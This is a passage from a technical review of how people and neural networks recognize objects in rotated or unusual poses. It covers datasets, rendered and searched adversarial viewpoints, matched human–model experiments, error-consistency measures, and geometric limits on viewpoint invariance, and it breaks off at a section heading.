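| CO3D | Full circle | Structure-from-motion, relative to other frames | Undersides, views from directly above |
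| MVImgNet | Part of a circle | Structure-from-motion, relative to other frames | Undersides, often the far side |
| uCO3D | Full circle at varying heights | Structure-from-motion, aligned to the ground | Undersides |
| ImageNet3D | Mostly level with the object | A person aligns a model with each photograph | Views from above and below |
| Every9D-22M | All directions, taking all categories together | Reference objects and automatic alignment | Undersides of objects that rest upright |

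Every9D-22M covers a wide range of viewing directions, which Sommer and colleagues measured relative to each object's own front and top. A book usually lies with its front cover facing up, so a camera above it records a frontal view, while a camera above a bicycle records a view of its top. The collection as a whole can therefore include every direction even if nobody filmed a bicycle from below.

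The choice of collection affects what a network learns. Sommer and colleagues trained the same kind of network on different collections to estimate pose. The network trained on ImageNet3D estimated orientation to within 30° for 64.2% of that collection's test images, but for only 28.0% of Every9D-22M's. They attribute such drops in accuracy to ImageNet3D's narrow range of viewpoints, although the two collections also contain different categories.

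ObjectNet's workers could turn a small, light object such as a teapot upside down, but a photograph of a full-size bus on its roof would be hard to find in any of these collections. Researchers have mostly used toys or computer graphics to show heavy objects from every side.

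## Average and worst-case accuracy on rendered rotations

A renderer is a program that computes a picture from a camera position, a light source, a background and a three-dimensional model of an object. An experimenter can turn the model by two degrees without changing anything else, so any change in a network's answer comes from the turn and the new shading it produces. Unusual poses, such as a bus on its roof, are also as easy to render as ordinary ones.

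The main tests of this kind date from 2018 to 2023, before models such as Gemini 1.5, so their scores describe older networks.

Researchers score these tests in two ways. Average accuracy is the share of poses at which the network gives the right label. Worst-case accuracy is the share of objects it labels correctly at every pose, or in practice at the hardest pose a search can find.

Average and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. Suppose two networks each see 100 objects at 180 angles. The first mislabels every object at nine of the angles, so its average accuracy is 95% and its worst-case accuracy is 0%. The second labels 60 objects correctly at every angle and the other 40 at none, so it scores 60% on both measures.

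Random testing can also miss a small region of failures. If all orientations are equally likely, the fraction within an angle *θ* of any given orientation is (*θ* − sin *θ*)/π, with *θ* in radians. For 10°, this is about one orientation in 3,550. If a network failed on an object only in such a region, a test with 1,000 random orientations would miss the failure about three times in four. A search is more likely to find it because it uses the network's earlier outputs to choose the next pose.

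### Accuracy at each angle

Abbas and Deny measured average accuracy with ObjectPose, a set of 27,540 pictures of 17 objects, including an airliner, a forklift and a park bench. They placed each object upright against two photographs of suitable places and a plain gray background. Then they rotated it through a full circle in steps of 2° about each of three axes, which gives 180 × 3 × 3 = 1,620 pictures per object. They chose axes that produce unusual poses, so they did not, for example, rotate a truck about its vertical axis. The 1,683 pictures within 10° of upright served as a control.

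All 38 networks were less accurate on the rotated objects than on the control. The drop averaged 29.5 percentage points and ranged from 14.5 to 45.5. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop.

These averages don't show the large differences in accuracy between objects. In an extra test with objects rotated about two axes, Noisy Student recognized a forklift in all 100 poses but mistook a mountain bike for a unicycle or a tricycle in some poses. It also mistook a hammerhead shark for a tiger shark when the head wasn't visible, an error that Abbas and Deny would expect people to make too.

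For rotations in depth, accuracy was lowest at 90°. A likely reason is that a quarter turn often replaces an object's familiar side with its top, underside or end, while a half turn can show a similar outline upside down.

Most networks were only slightly more accurate with in-plane rotation than with rotation in depth, so hidden surfaces cannot explain most of their losses. The best networks were more accurate with in-plane rotation across the full range of angles. The two Noisy Student networks were especially accurate when the whole picture turned, perhaps because they were trained on rotated copies of photographs, but they still lost accuracy when only the object turned.

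Replacing the photograph behind a rotated object with plain gray made most networks less accurate but the best ones more accurate. Rotating the background behind an upright object made the weaker networks less accurate but didn't affect the best ones. Abbas and Deny conclude that upright backgrounds help weaker networks, while the best networks lose accuracy when a rotated object doesn't match its background. Part of the best networks' drop in accuracy on ObjectPose therefore comes from this mismatch rather than the pose.

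They also tested the networks on about 10,000 frames from the walk-around videos of CO3D. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, and four networks were about equally accurate on both. The loss may be smaller only because views from a walk around an object are less unusual than those in ObjectPose.

### Rotation combined with small size

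Because objects in the world are often both rotated and far away, Abbas and Deny rotated each object randomly about all three axes and moved it away from the camera. At the farthest distance, they could barely recognize the object themselves. Rotating objects about three axes instead of one lowered the networks' accuracy by another 6 to 16.5 percentage points. When the objects also varied in size, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points lower than for upright objects at normal size. Noisy Student was again the most accurate, at 75%.

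A simple model predicted these scores well for most networks. It multiplies the accuracies for the two separate changes:

*p*(rotated and small) = *p*(rotated) × *p*(small)

For example, a network that correctly recognizes 70% of rotated objects and 60% of small ones should recognize 42% of objects that are both, if success with one change is independent of success with the other. The figure would be 60% if the failures under the two changes overlapped as much as possible, and 30% if they overlapped as little as possible.

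Abbas and Deny infer that networks should be fragile when many changes occur together. If accuracies multiplied, a network with 90% accuracy on each of five changes would be right only 59% of the time when all five occurred at once. But they tested only rotation and size.

### Twelve random views of each object

ObjectPose has only one 3D model per category, while the Objaverse test by Deitke and colleagues covers about 47,000 objects, each shown in 12 random orientations against a gray background. Seven versions of CLIP classified the pictures into roughly 1,200 categories. They were right on 21.4% to 32.9% of the pictures and recognized 43.9% to 52.3% of the objects in at least one orientation.

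Deitke and colleagues use the second score to represent performance on a canonical view, and attribute the gap between the two scores to unusual orientations. But 12 random orientations often don't include an ordinary one. For about 44% of objects, none of the 12 would put the object's top within 30° of straight up.

Other objects may be hard to recognize from any side, since Objaverse includes cartoonish and abstract models. The version of CLIP that recognized 52.3% of objects at least once failed on the other 47.7% in all 12 orientations. If every picture had been equally hard, it would have failed in all 12 on fewer than 2% of the objects. The test doesn't include an upright picture of each object, so its results don't show whether the object or the pose caused a failure.

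### Searching for poses that fail

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn and colleagues deliberately looked for failures. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that Inception-v3 recognized from ordinary views. Twenty of the 30 were vehicles. They described each pose with six numbers, three for position and three for rotation.

The search starts from a wrong label, such as "bobsled" for a fire truck, and looks for the pose at which the network finds that label most probable:

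*w*\* = arg max *f*ₜ(*R*(*w*))

*w* is the list of numbers that define the pose, *R*(*w*) is the rendered picture and *f*ₜ is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label *t*. The search first tries 300 random poses and keeps the best. It then shifts each number slightly in both directions to measure how the probability changes, adjusts all the numbers accordingly, and repeats this for 100 steps.

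For each object, Alcorn and colleagues searched for poses that would produce each of the 50 wrong labels seen most often in random poses. The search succeeded in 92% of attempts for the median object. Trying more random poses succeeded in 78%, so most targets could be reached without a sophisticated search.

Their best-known result, that the network misclassifies 97% of poses, is an average, not a worst case. It covers three million random poses of each object, split evenly across three lighting conditions. The network labeled the median object correctly in 3.09% of its poses. Accuracy was lowest for the jeep, at 0.29%, and highest for the umbrella, at 49.88%. The network's typical confidence was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right, so its near-certain error on the fire truck was unusual.

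The 97% figure also reflects more than rotation, because the objects varied in position and distance. The network recognized them mostly when they were close to the camera. Yet in the same test it mislabelled three soccer balls only 4% to 5% of the time. Since a soccer ball looks much the same from every side, the low error rate shows that distance and position alone do not always cause failure. The error rates for a volleyball and a ping-pong ball were 47% and 48%, though many of the wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball".

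Alcorn and colleagues also took poses that the network got right and changed one number at a time to random values. New pitch angles caused errors 83% of the time, new roll angles and new distances 81%, and new yaw angles 69%. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically between 8° and 10°. The starting poses included odd ones that the network happened to get right, so this result doesn't imply that networks usually fail when an upright truck is tilted by 8°. On ObjectPose, the widely used network ResNet-50 was right on 93% of pictures within 10° of upright.

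Other networks also failed on the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet, a network from 2012, was wrong on 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 on 99.4%. The AlexNet result is weak evidence that errors carry over between networks, because AlexNet was also wrong on 99.67% of random poses.

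On 13 objects, YOLOv3, a network that both locates and labels objects, failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, but on only 19% of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence. The two networks had trained on different collections of photographs, so the difficulty of these poses is not specific to one network or training set.

### Searching around real objects

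Alcorn and colleagues' search needs a three-dimensional model, which most real objects don't have. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a neural radiance field, or NeRF, a small network that learns the appearance of one object or scene from photographs taken at known camera positions. The network returns a color and a density for a given point in space and viewing direction.

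To compute a pixel, a program follows a straight line from the camera through that pixel, takes the color *c*ᵢ and density *τ*ᵢ at a series of points, and adds up the colors:

pixel color = Σ *T*ᵢ*α*ᵢ*c*ᵢ, where *α*ᵢ = 1 − exp(−*τ*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ)

Here *δ*ᵢ is the distance to the next point and *α*ᵢ is the share of light that point *i* blocks. *T*ᵢ is the share that gets past all the points in front of point *i*. A dense point thus hides whatever lies behind it. Training adjusts the network's colors and densities until the computed pixels match the photographs. The network can then produce pictures from new viewpoints.

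ViewFool searches for a whole distribution of bad viewpoints. A single bad viewpoint would be less useful, because nobody can place a camera at it exactly and because a flaw in the radiance field might be what misleads the classifier there. The search therefore chooses a distribution *p* to maximize

average loss over *p* + *λH*(*p*)

The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The entropy *H*(*p*) measures how spread out the viewpoints are, and *λ* sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the distribution would shrink towards a single viewpoint.

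The distribution is roughly bell-shaped, with a center and a spread for each of the camera's six position and rotation parameters. In each of 100 rounds, the program draws 50 viewpoints, renders them and records the loss. It then shifts the center and adjusts the spread to favor viewpoints with high loss. Dong and colleagues limited the camera's range to keep the objects recognizable to people.

They first tested the method on 100 computer models of objects, whose true appearance they could also render from any viewpoint. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes a picture as a set of patches.

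| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Views used to train the radiance fields | 80.7% | 79.3% |
| Random views within the search limits | 46.0% | 52.5% |
| Views drawn from the distribution found | 11.2% | 17.9% |
| View at the center of that distribution | 2% | 8% |
| The same central view, rendered from the original model | 9% | 12% |

ResNet-50 correctly classified almost half of the random views but recognized only two of the 100 objects from the central viewpoint. Flaws in the radiance fields explain little of this drop, since ResNet-50 recognized only nine objects when Dong and colleagues rendered the original 3D models from that viewpoint.

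The gap between average and worst-case scores can be even larger for networks with higher average accuracy. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, ran the same comparison on several classifiers. ResNet-50 was right on 35.9% of random views and 8.5% of views that ViewFool found, a drop of 27 points. Swin-B, another transformer, dropped 54 points, from 80.1% to 26.2%.

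Dong and colleagues also photographed eight real objects with a phone, ran the search, and then filmed each object from around the viewpoint it had found. ResNet-50 mislabelled between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven of the objects, including a pineapple, a keyboard and a shoe. It never mislabelled the eighth, an orange, which, like a soccer ball, has hardly any unusual views.

ImageNet-V is a fixed test set made from these searches. It contains 10,000 pictures on white backgrounds, 100 for each of the 100 computer models, at viewpoints drawn from the distributions that ViewFool found for ResNet-50. Most of the 40 classifiers Dong and colleagues tested scored between 70% and 80% on natural views, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%. For classifiers other than ResNet-50, the ImageNet-V scores are neither averages over all views nor true worst cases, because ViewFool searched for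 views that ResNet-50 misclassifies. A new search against each classifier would probably give lower scores, but a search took about 4.5 hours per object.

Ruan and colleagues later built ImageNet-V+, with nearly 100,000 pictures of 1,000 objects. Their search can find several separate groups of viewpoints that cause errors for one object, whereas ViewFool's distribution has a single center. The best ordinary classifier scored 29.37%, while a ViT-B/16 trained on views from such searches reached 75.49%.

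### Failures inside the training range

Most of these failures involve poses that are rare in training photographs. Madan and colleagues tested whether networks also fail on viewpoints within their training range, in *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021). They rendered objects from ShapeNet, a library of three-dimensional models, with camera and lighting settings drawn evenly from fixed ranges. They trained networks on some of these images and tested them on new ones drawn from the same ranges.

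Transformers still made errors on the new pictures, as did convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The search also found many failures after only subtle changes in camera position or lighting. Like ViewFool's search, it uses only the network's outputs.

Photographers' habits cannot explain these failures, because the training pictures covered the whole range evenly. A finite set of pictures still leaves gaps between viewpoints, so denser training data might remove some of the errors. Some of the settings turn objects upside down, which Madan and colleagues note is harder for people too. Still, the result shows that a network trained on the full range of viewpoints can have a low worst-case score, which weakens the idea that networks fail only on kinds of view missing from their training data.

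### Whether the renderings are to blame

Results on the near-upright pictures in ObjectPose are further evidence that networks do not fail just because renderings look unfamiliar. All 38 networks were more accurate on these pictures than on ImageNet photographs, and most scored above 80%.

This result was partly guaranteed for ResNet-50, because Abbas and Deny had tried about 30 objects and kept the 17 that it labelled correctly at least 90% of the time when nearly upright. Abbas and Deny did not use the other networks to select objects, so those networks' high scores are better evidence that the renderings were recognizable.

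A near-upright control cannot reveal flaws that show only at odd angles, such as an underside of a truck that an artist modelled with little detail. To compare renderings with real photographs in unusual poses, Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, and rendered their 3D models in matching poses. The network also mislabelled 98.3% of the renderings matched to photographs with unusual views. It correctly labelled about 45% of those matched to ordinary-looking photographs, so in these cases it recognized the models more easily than the real objects.

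These photographs show that the failures also occur outside computer graphics, but not how often, because Alcorn and colleagues picked only photographs that the network got wrong. Dong and colleagues' phone videos avoid this problem because the team chose the objects before knowing which viewpoints would fail. They placed white paper under the eight objects to simplify the background, then repeated the search with a chair, a keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light, this time without the paper. They found viewpoints from which ResNet-50 mislabelled real photographs of all four.

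## Humans and networks tested on the same images

Researchers have mostly tested people and networks in separate experiments, with different images, answer choices and time limits. To check the first two premises of the argument together, researchers have to give people and networks the same test.

### What a fair comparison requires

Comparing people with networks requires, at a minimum, the same images, answer choices and scoring for both. Experimenters also have to report how long people saw each image, because viewing time can determine whether people or networks score higher. In *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people answered 960 two-choice questions about images. They were right 66.9% of the time when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, and 81.0% of the time when they read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted. Of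 20 vision-language models given the same questions, 13 beat the lower human score and six beat the higher one. Of 101 papers introducing tests of this kind, Kang and colleagues found only one that gave a time limit for its human participants.

Researchers cannot match viewing time exactly between humans and networks, because most networks have no equivalent of a brief glimpse. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) argue in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that any comparison of accuracy must account for people's viewing time. In one of their case studies, they made the conditions for humans and machines more alike, and a previously reported difference in object recognition disappeared.

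Many matched tests use forced choice, in which the participant must pick one of the listed answers. This gives people and networks the same options, but correct guesses raise the scores. With two options, a person who recognizes 40% of the objects and guesses the rest will score about 70%.

To limit viewing time, experimenters usually follow the image with a meaningless pattern such as a colored checkerboard, which is called backward masking. In feedforward processing, signals from the eye make a first pass through a series of visual areas in the brain. In recurrent processing, signals travel back to earlier areas and sideways within each area. According to *Beyond core object recognition*, a mask disrupts recurrent processing and leaves the first pass relatively intact. People who see masked images are therefore more comparable with feedforward networks, which process an image in a single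 pass from the first layer to the last. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* notes that the separation is imperfect, because feedforward and recurrent activity soon overlap in time and in the same brain areas.

### An experiment with 51 objects

Ollikka and colleagues chose 51 three-dimensional models, each from a different ImageNet category. Every object had a clear upright pose and looked different from different sides, which ruled out balls and pens. They rendered each object without a background in 180 random rotations and had EfficientNet, the most accurate network in Abbas and Deny's ObjectPose test, label the images. For each object they kept one upright image, one rotated image that EfficientNet labelled correctly and one rotated image that it mislabelled. EfficientNet made no errors on six objects, so the final set had 147 images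 (51 + 51 + 45).

Each image came with two labels, the correct one and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's output. If EfficientNet had mislabelled the image, the wrong label was the one it gave. Otherwise, the wrong label was usually EfficientNet's second-ranked label.

Half of the 24 participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering checkerboard then appeared for half a second, followed by the two names. Nobody saw an object in more than one pose, because recognizing it once makes it easier to recognize from another angle. Afterwards, participants judged the same images again with no time limit and with the names visible from the start, taking two seconds on average.

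For the five image classifiers, Ollikka and colleagues counted whichever of the two names had the higher output as the model's answer. They also tested seven vision-language models. SigLIP scored how well each name fit an image, while the others, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, answered in words.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
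| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With unlimited viewing time, people were as accurate on rotated objects as on upright ones. Cutting the viewing time to 40 milliseconds lowered their accuracy by 8 points on upright objects and 29 on rotated ones, which brought them to about the level of the image classifiers. The first premise therefore holds only when people have time to look. The second holds for the classifiers and most of the vision-language models, but not for Gemini.

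There were only 96 rotated images, so small differences between the vision-language models mean little, and Claude 3 Opus's 45.8% can't be distinguished from guessing. Ollikka and colleagues counted any answer other than the two names as wrong, but they left out images for which a model gave no answer, as happened when a few images set off Gemini's safety filter. Swapping the order of the names had no effect, but on the images that EfficientNet had mislabelled, rewording the question lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

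### Possible biases in the test

The choice of images put networks at a disadvantage. EfficientNet had mislabelled 45 of the 96 rotated images, although Ollikka and colleagues report that it fails on only 14.5% of random poses. The five classifiers tended to fail on the same images, averaging 80.0% on the rotated images that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong. People did about equally well on both. If EfficientNet's failures had made up 14.5% of the rotated images, the classifiers would have averaged about 76% instead of 67.1%.

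To check whether the choice of images had put networks at a disadvantage, Ollikka and colleagues separately analyzed the rotated images that EfficientNet classified correctly, which should favor networks. The best classifier scored 82% on these images and people scored nearly 100%, so the choice of images explains only part of the gap.

The two names may have helped people too. Someone who doesn't recognize a rotated stretcher at first may recognize it after reading the word "stretcher". The names can't help an image classifier in this way, because it computes probabilities for all 1,000 categories before the experimenters compare the probabilities of the two names. They can help vision-language models that answer in words, which receive the names along with the image. Asking both people and models to name the object without options would remove this help.

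The names also make the effect of viewing time harder to interpret. People with unlimited time saw the names from the start, and they had already seen the images once. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, reading the question first raised accuracy by 5.2 points when viewing time was unlimited. Some of the rise from 88.4% to 98.9% may therefore have come from the names or the repetition, although Ollikka and colleagues consider the effect of repetition negligible. The rise from 69.8% to 88.4% is better evidence that time matters, because the two groups' procedures differed only in how long the image was visible.

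The missing background limits what the scores say about real scenes, where the surroundings can help or mislead both people and networks.

### A test with 16 categories

In a second matched test, the answer choices gave people less help. For *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024) had 15 people sort pictures of 176 objects, rotated in depth, into 16 categories. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and people then had up to 1.5 seconds to answer. Each person completed 1,280 trials after practice, compared with 49 timed trials per person in Ollikka and colleagues' experiment.

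People were consistently more accurate than the networks, but accuracy fell in much the same way for both as the angle of rotation increased. Side views were hard for both, and views from above or below were harder. Like the scores at 150 milliseconds in Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, these results show that people can outperform image classifiers on rotated objects even after a short, masked view.

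Earlier work had also found that the same changes are hard for people and networks. In *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016) tested 89 people and two networks on images of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals. People saw each image for 25 milliseconds or less. Rotation in depth was by far the hardest change for both, followed by changes in size, in-plane rotation and position. The researchers took this agreement as a sign that such networks are reasonable models of the first feedforward pass in human vision.

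The two studies of rotated objects reached different conclusions about what makes one network better than another. Ollikka and colleagues report that neither architecture nor the size of the training set affected performance, with Gemini as the exception, but they compared only five image classifiers. Al-Tahan and colleagues compared a wider range of networks and estimated that the type of training explained roughly 20% of the variation among them, the number of training images 15% and the size of the network 5%. Whether the network was convolutional or a transformer mattered little. It is less clear which type of training works best. The 2024 paper favors semi-supervised training, which uses labels for only some of the images, while Al-Tahan's thesis, *Invariant Object Recognition in Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, favors unsupervised training, which uses none.

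### Whether people and networks make the same errors

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to detect this. The calculation starts from the observed agreement, which is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Accurate observers will often agree by chance, so the next step is to work out how often two observers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ would agree if their errors were unrelated:

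expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, observers with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 should agree on 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 of the images by chance. If they actually agree on 0.80, *κ* is 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. A *κ* of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts.

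Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to altered pictures such as silhouettes and line drawings. Networks agreed with one another more than people did, and agreement between people and networks was close to zero for two of the three kinds of picture. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks probably use very different strategies. They reasoned that observers who use the same strategy should make similar errors, although similar errors would not prove that the strategy is the same.

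In Ollikka and colleagues' test of rotated objects, the five classifiers' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with those of people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds. Al-Tahan and colleagues also tested rotated objects and found the same pattern, with high consistency among most networks, moderate consistency among people and low consistency between people and networks. They suggest that networks may agree because they often learn from the same images, whereas every person has seen different things.

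However, *κ* also depends on accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that *κ* cannot be high when two observers differ greatly in accuracy, and that it is always zero if exactly one of them makes no errors. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low agreement in earlier comparisons of people and networks to such differences. This matters less in Ollikka and colleagues' comparison, because people given 40 milliseconds and the classifiers had similar accuracy on rotated objects. With unlimited time, people made too few errors for the measure to be useful.

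The small number of images is a more serious weakness. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, and in their simulations the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. Ollikka and colleagues used 96 rotated images and gave no confidence intervals for *κ*. Their significance test also probably overstates the evidence, because it treated every pair of observers as independent although each network belonged to several pairs.

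Guessing also lowers *κ*. Suppose people at 40 milliseconds either recognized an object or guessed. A score of 69.8% would then mean they guessed on about 60% of the images. Two people who recognized the same objects would have a *κ* of only about 0.28, because their guesses would match no more often than chance. A classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, but noise in people's answers could still partly explain the low consistency between people and networks. Al-Tahan and colleagues' result is stronger evidence of a difference in strategy, because people agreed more with one another than with the networks despite this noise.

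### Why a longer look helps

Ollikka and colleagues consider three explanations for why people improve with time. One is that people accumulate evidence. Coarse and fine details reach the brain's visual areas at different times, and a longer look helps average out noise.

Another explanation is recurrent processing within the visual system. Processing is mainly feedforward for roughly the first 80 milliseconds, so a mask that appears after 40 milliseconds could interrupt recurrent processing that a mask after 150 milliseconds would leave time for. This is compatible with the first explanation, since recurrent circuits may accumulate the evidence.

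The third possibility is that other parts of the brain become involved, for example by directing the eyes to different parts of the object and combining the views. Ollikka and colleagues note that this begins at least 150 milliseconds after the first glance, so it cannot explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. Mental rotation is also too slow to finish in that time, although people could have continued it from memory before answering.

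Most evidence for the role of recurrence comes from other kinds of difficult images. In *Beyond core object recognition*, masks made people worse at recognizing partly hidden objects but not fully visible ones. This fits the idea that people need recurrent processing for harder images, though a mask could also interrupt the accumulation of evidence.

If recurrence explains the human advantage, adding it to networks might help them. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) tested a version of this idea by comparing 15 networks, some recurrent and some feedforward, with 218 people. The people saw objects for 50 milliseconds, with or without a mask, and some of the objects were partly covered, scrambled or set against clutter. Larger networks did better whether or not they were recurrent, and recurrent networks were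 no better than feedforward ones at reproducing people's pattern of errors. None of the objects was in an unusual pose, and recurrence in these networks may work differently from recurrence in the brain. Still, the result gives little reason to expect the kinds of recurrence tested to be enough to make networks recognize objects as people do.

### Gemini and newer models

Ollikka and colleagues offer several possible reasons for Gemini's success. It may have tried matching each of the two names to the image, as people can. It may have trained on more images, or on more images of rotated objects. It may even have trained on the test objects, since their three-dimensional models were available online.

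The chance to reconsider the names cannot fully explain Gemini's score, because GPT-4o and the Claude models had it too and scored much lower. It may not be necessary for a fairly high score either. SigLIP did almost as well as GPT-4o, although it encodes the image separately from the names and so cannot reinterpret the image in light of them. Too little is known about Gemini's training to choose among the other explanations. Testing it on new objects that have never been online would at least show whether its score depended on having images of these objects in its training data.

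Gemini's score is a counterexample to the claim that neural networks in general fail on unusual poses. Gemini may still represent objects differently from people, and error consistency cannot be used to test this on these images because Gemini and people both make so few errors.

No matched test of naming objects in unusual poses appears to include a model from 2026. Recent results on other visual tasks are mixed. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5% on Kang and colleagues' questions, compared with people's best score of 81.0%. *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) found that vision-language models outperformed people who saw heavily covered objects for 200 milliseconds. But in *GestaltBench* (2026), a test of figures that viewers recognize only by combining separate visual cues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified 18.3% of the 60 figures on one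 form, while the two people who took the same form averaged 66.7%.

Other matched tests from 2026 use rotated objects or letters but do not ask participants or models to name them. *Rotated, but How Far?* and *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* have people and models judge rotations, and *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* has them match shapes. Results vary so much across tasks that a newer model's score on one of these tests is a poor guide to how it would do on Ollikka and colleagues' images.

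## What one view of an object reveals about its other views

A network may fail on an unfamiliar view because it learned too little from its training images or because the images did not contain enough information. Geometry helps distinguish these cases because it limits how much anyone can infer about one view of an object from the others.

### What a picture leaves out

The simplest model of a camera is orthographic projection, which is accurate when an object is far away compared with its own depth. A point with horizontal position *X*, height *Y* and depth *Z* appears in the picture at (*X*, *Y*), and the depth drops out. If the object turns by an angle *θ* about a vertical axis, the point keeps its height and its horizontal position becomes

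*x*(*θ*) = *X* cos *θ* + *Z* sin *θ*

Suppose a point has *X* = 2. A 60° turn moves it to *X* = 1.87 if its depth is 1, but to *X* = 0.13 if its depth is −1. The picture at 0° is the same in both cases, so it does not determine where the point will go.

Opaque surfaces also hide whatever is behind them. The front view of an unfamiliar face does not contain enough information to predict its profile, as Riesenhuber and Poggio point out in *Neural mechanisms of object recognition*.

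Different solids can produce the same picture. *Limitations of non model-based vision* gives the example of a cylinder and a cone with its tip cut off. Viewed end-on, with the cone's wide end facing the viewer, both can look like the same plain disc.

### Why no invariant works for every object

A recognition system could avoid this problem by computing a number from the picture that is the same from every viewpoint but differs between objects. No such number exists if an object can be any set of points in space. Moses and Ullman, in *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes*, proved that a function that is invariant to viewpoint for all such objects has the same value for every picture, so it cannot tell any two objects apart. Burns, Weiss and Riseman (1993), in *View variation of point-set and line-segment features*, also found that no general invariant exists for any number of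 points, under either orthographic projection or true perspective, in which nearer things look larger.

Moses and Ullman's proof relies on pairs of objects that can produce the same picture. An invariant function gives the same value to every picture of an object, so two objects that share a picture must be given the same value. The theorem therefore follows if any two objects can be linked by a chain in which each object shares a picture with the next.

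Suppose A and B have five points each, and we move A's first point to the position of B's first point. A viewer looking along the line through the point's old and new positions sees no change, because both positions fall on the same spot in the picture. Doing the same for the other four points, one at a time, turns A into B without changing the function's value at any step. Objects with different numbers of points can be linked too, since two points look like one when the viewer lines them up.

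Each shared picture in this chain requires one exact viewing direction, so a function that failed only in such rare cases might still be useful. People make errors of this kind when they mistake a cube seen corner-on for a flat hexagon. Moses and Ullman therefore extended the proof to functions that make errors. The function must still be constant if it errs on less than about 14% of viewing directions for each object, including directions that cause errors for nearly identical objects. They reached the same result for pictures with shading, which record the brightness of small matte patches under varying light.

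The theorem is about separate points or patches, so it applies directly only to methods that begin by picking out such points in the image. It also covers only functions that must work for every possible object. It does not rule out methods that Moses and Ullman call "model-based", whose function depends on which objects they have to recognize. A trained network is model-based in this broad sense, because its weights depend on its training images. No network can be invariant to viewpoint for all possible objects and still tell them apart, but the theorem does not rule out a network that recognizes chairs and buses from nearly every side.

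### Narrowing the range of objects

A function that has to be invariant only for one class of objects may be able to tell some of them apart, depending on the class. Moses and Ullman showed, by much the same argument as before, that every invariant function is still constant if the class consists of all shapes within a certain distance of a prototype, such as an average face.

Bilateral symmetry does help. Take a point at (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) and its mirror twin at (−*X*, *Y*, *Z*). After any rotation and change of size, their horizontal positions in the picture are

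*s*(*Xr*₁ + *Yr*₂ + *Zr*₃) and *s*(−*Xr*₁ + *Yr*₂ + *Zr*₃)

where *s* is the change of size and the three *r* values depend on the rotation. Subtracting one from the other leaves 2*sXr*₁. Dividing this by the same difference for another mirror pair cancels *s* and *r*₁, which leaves only the ratio of the two *X* values. For example, if the outer corners of someone's eyes are 9 centimeters apart and the corners of the mouth are 5 centimeters apart, the two horizontal gaps keep the ratio 9 to 5 in every view that shows all four points.

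An invariant for all symmetric objects can depend only on these ratios. It cannot distinguish two faces that differ only in the length of the nose, because the tip of the nose lies on the plane of symmetry and so does not affect the ratios.

If an object is symmetric, one view of it can also be used to produce a second. Flipping a photograph of a car taken from its front left gives a picture of the car from its front right, apart from details such as lettering. Vetter, Poggio and Bülthoff (1992), in *3D Object Recognition*, call this a virtual view. In theory, one view of a symmetric object is then enough to recognize it from other directions, while an object without symmetry needs at least two. The exception is an exactly frontal view, because flipping it produces the same view.

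People seem to benefit from symmetry as well. After seeing one view of a wire-like object, they were right in 77% of trials with symmetric objects and 64% with asymmetric ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy also peaked near the virtual views.

### Calculating a new view from two others

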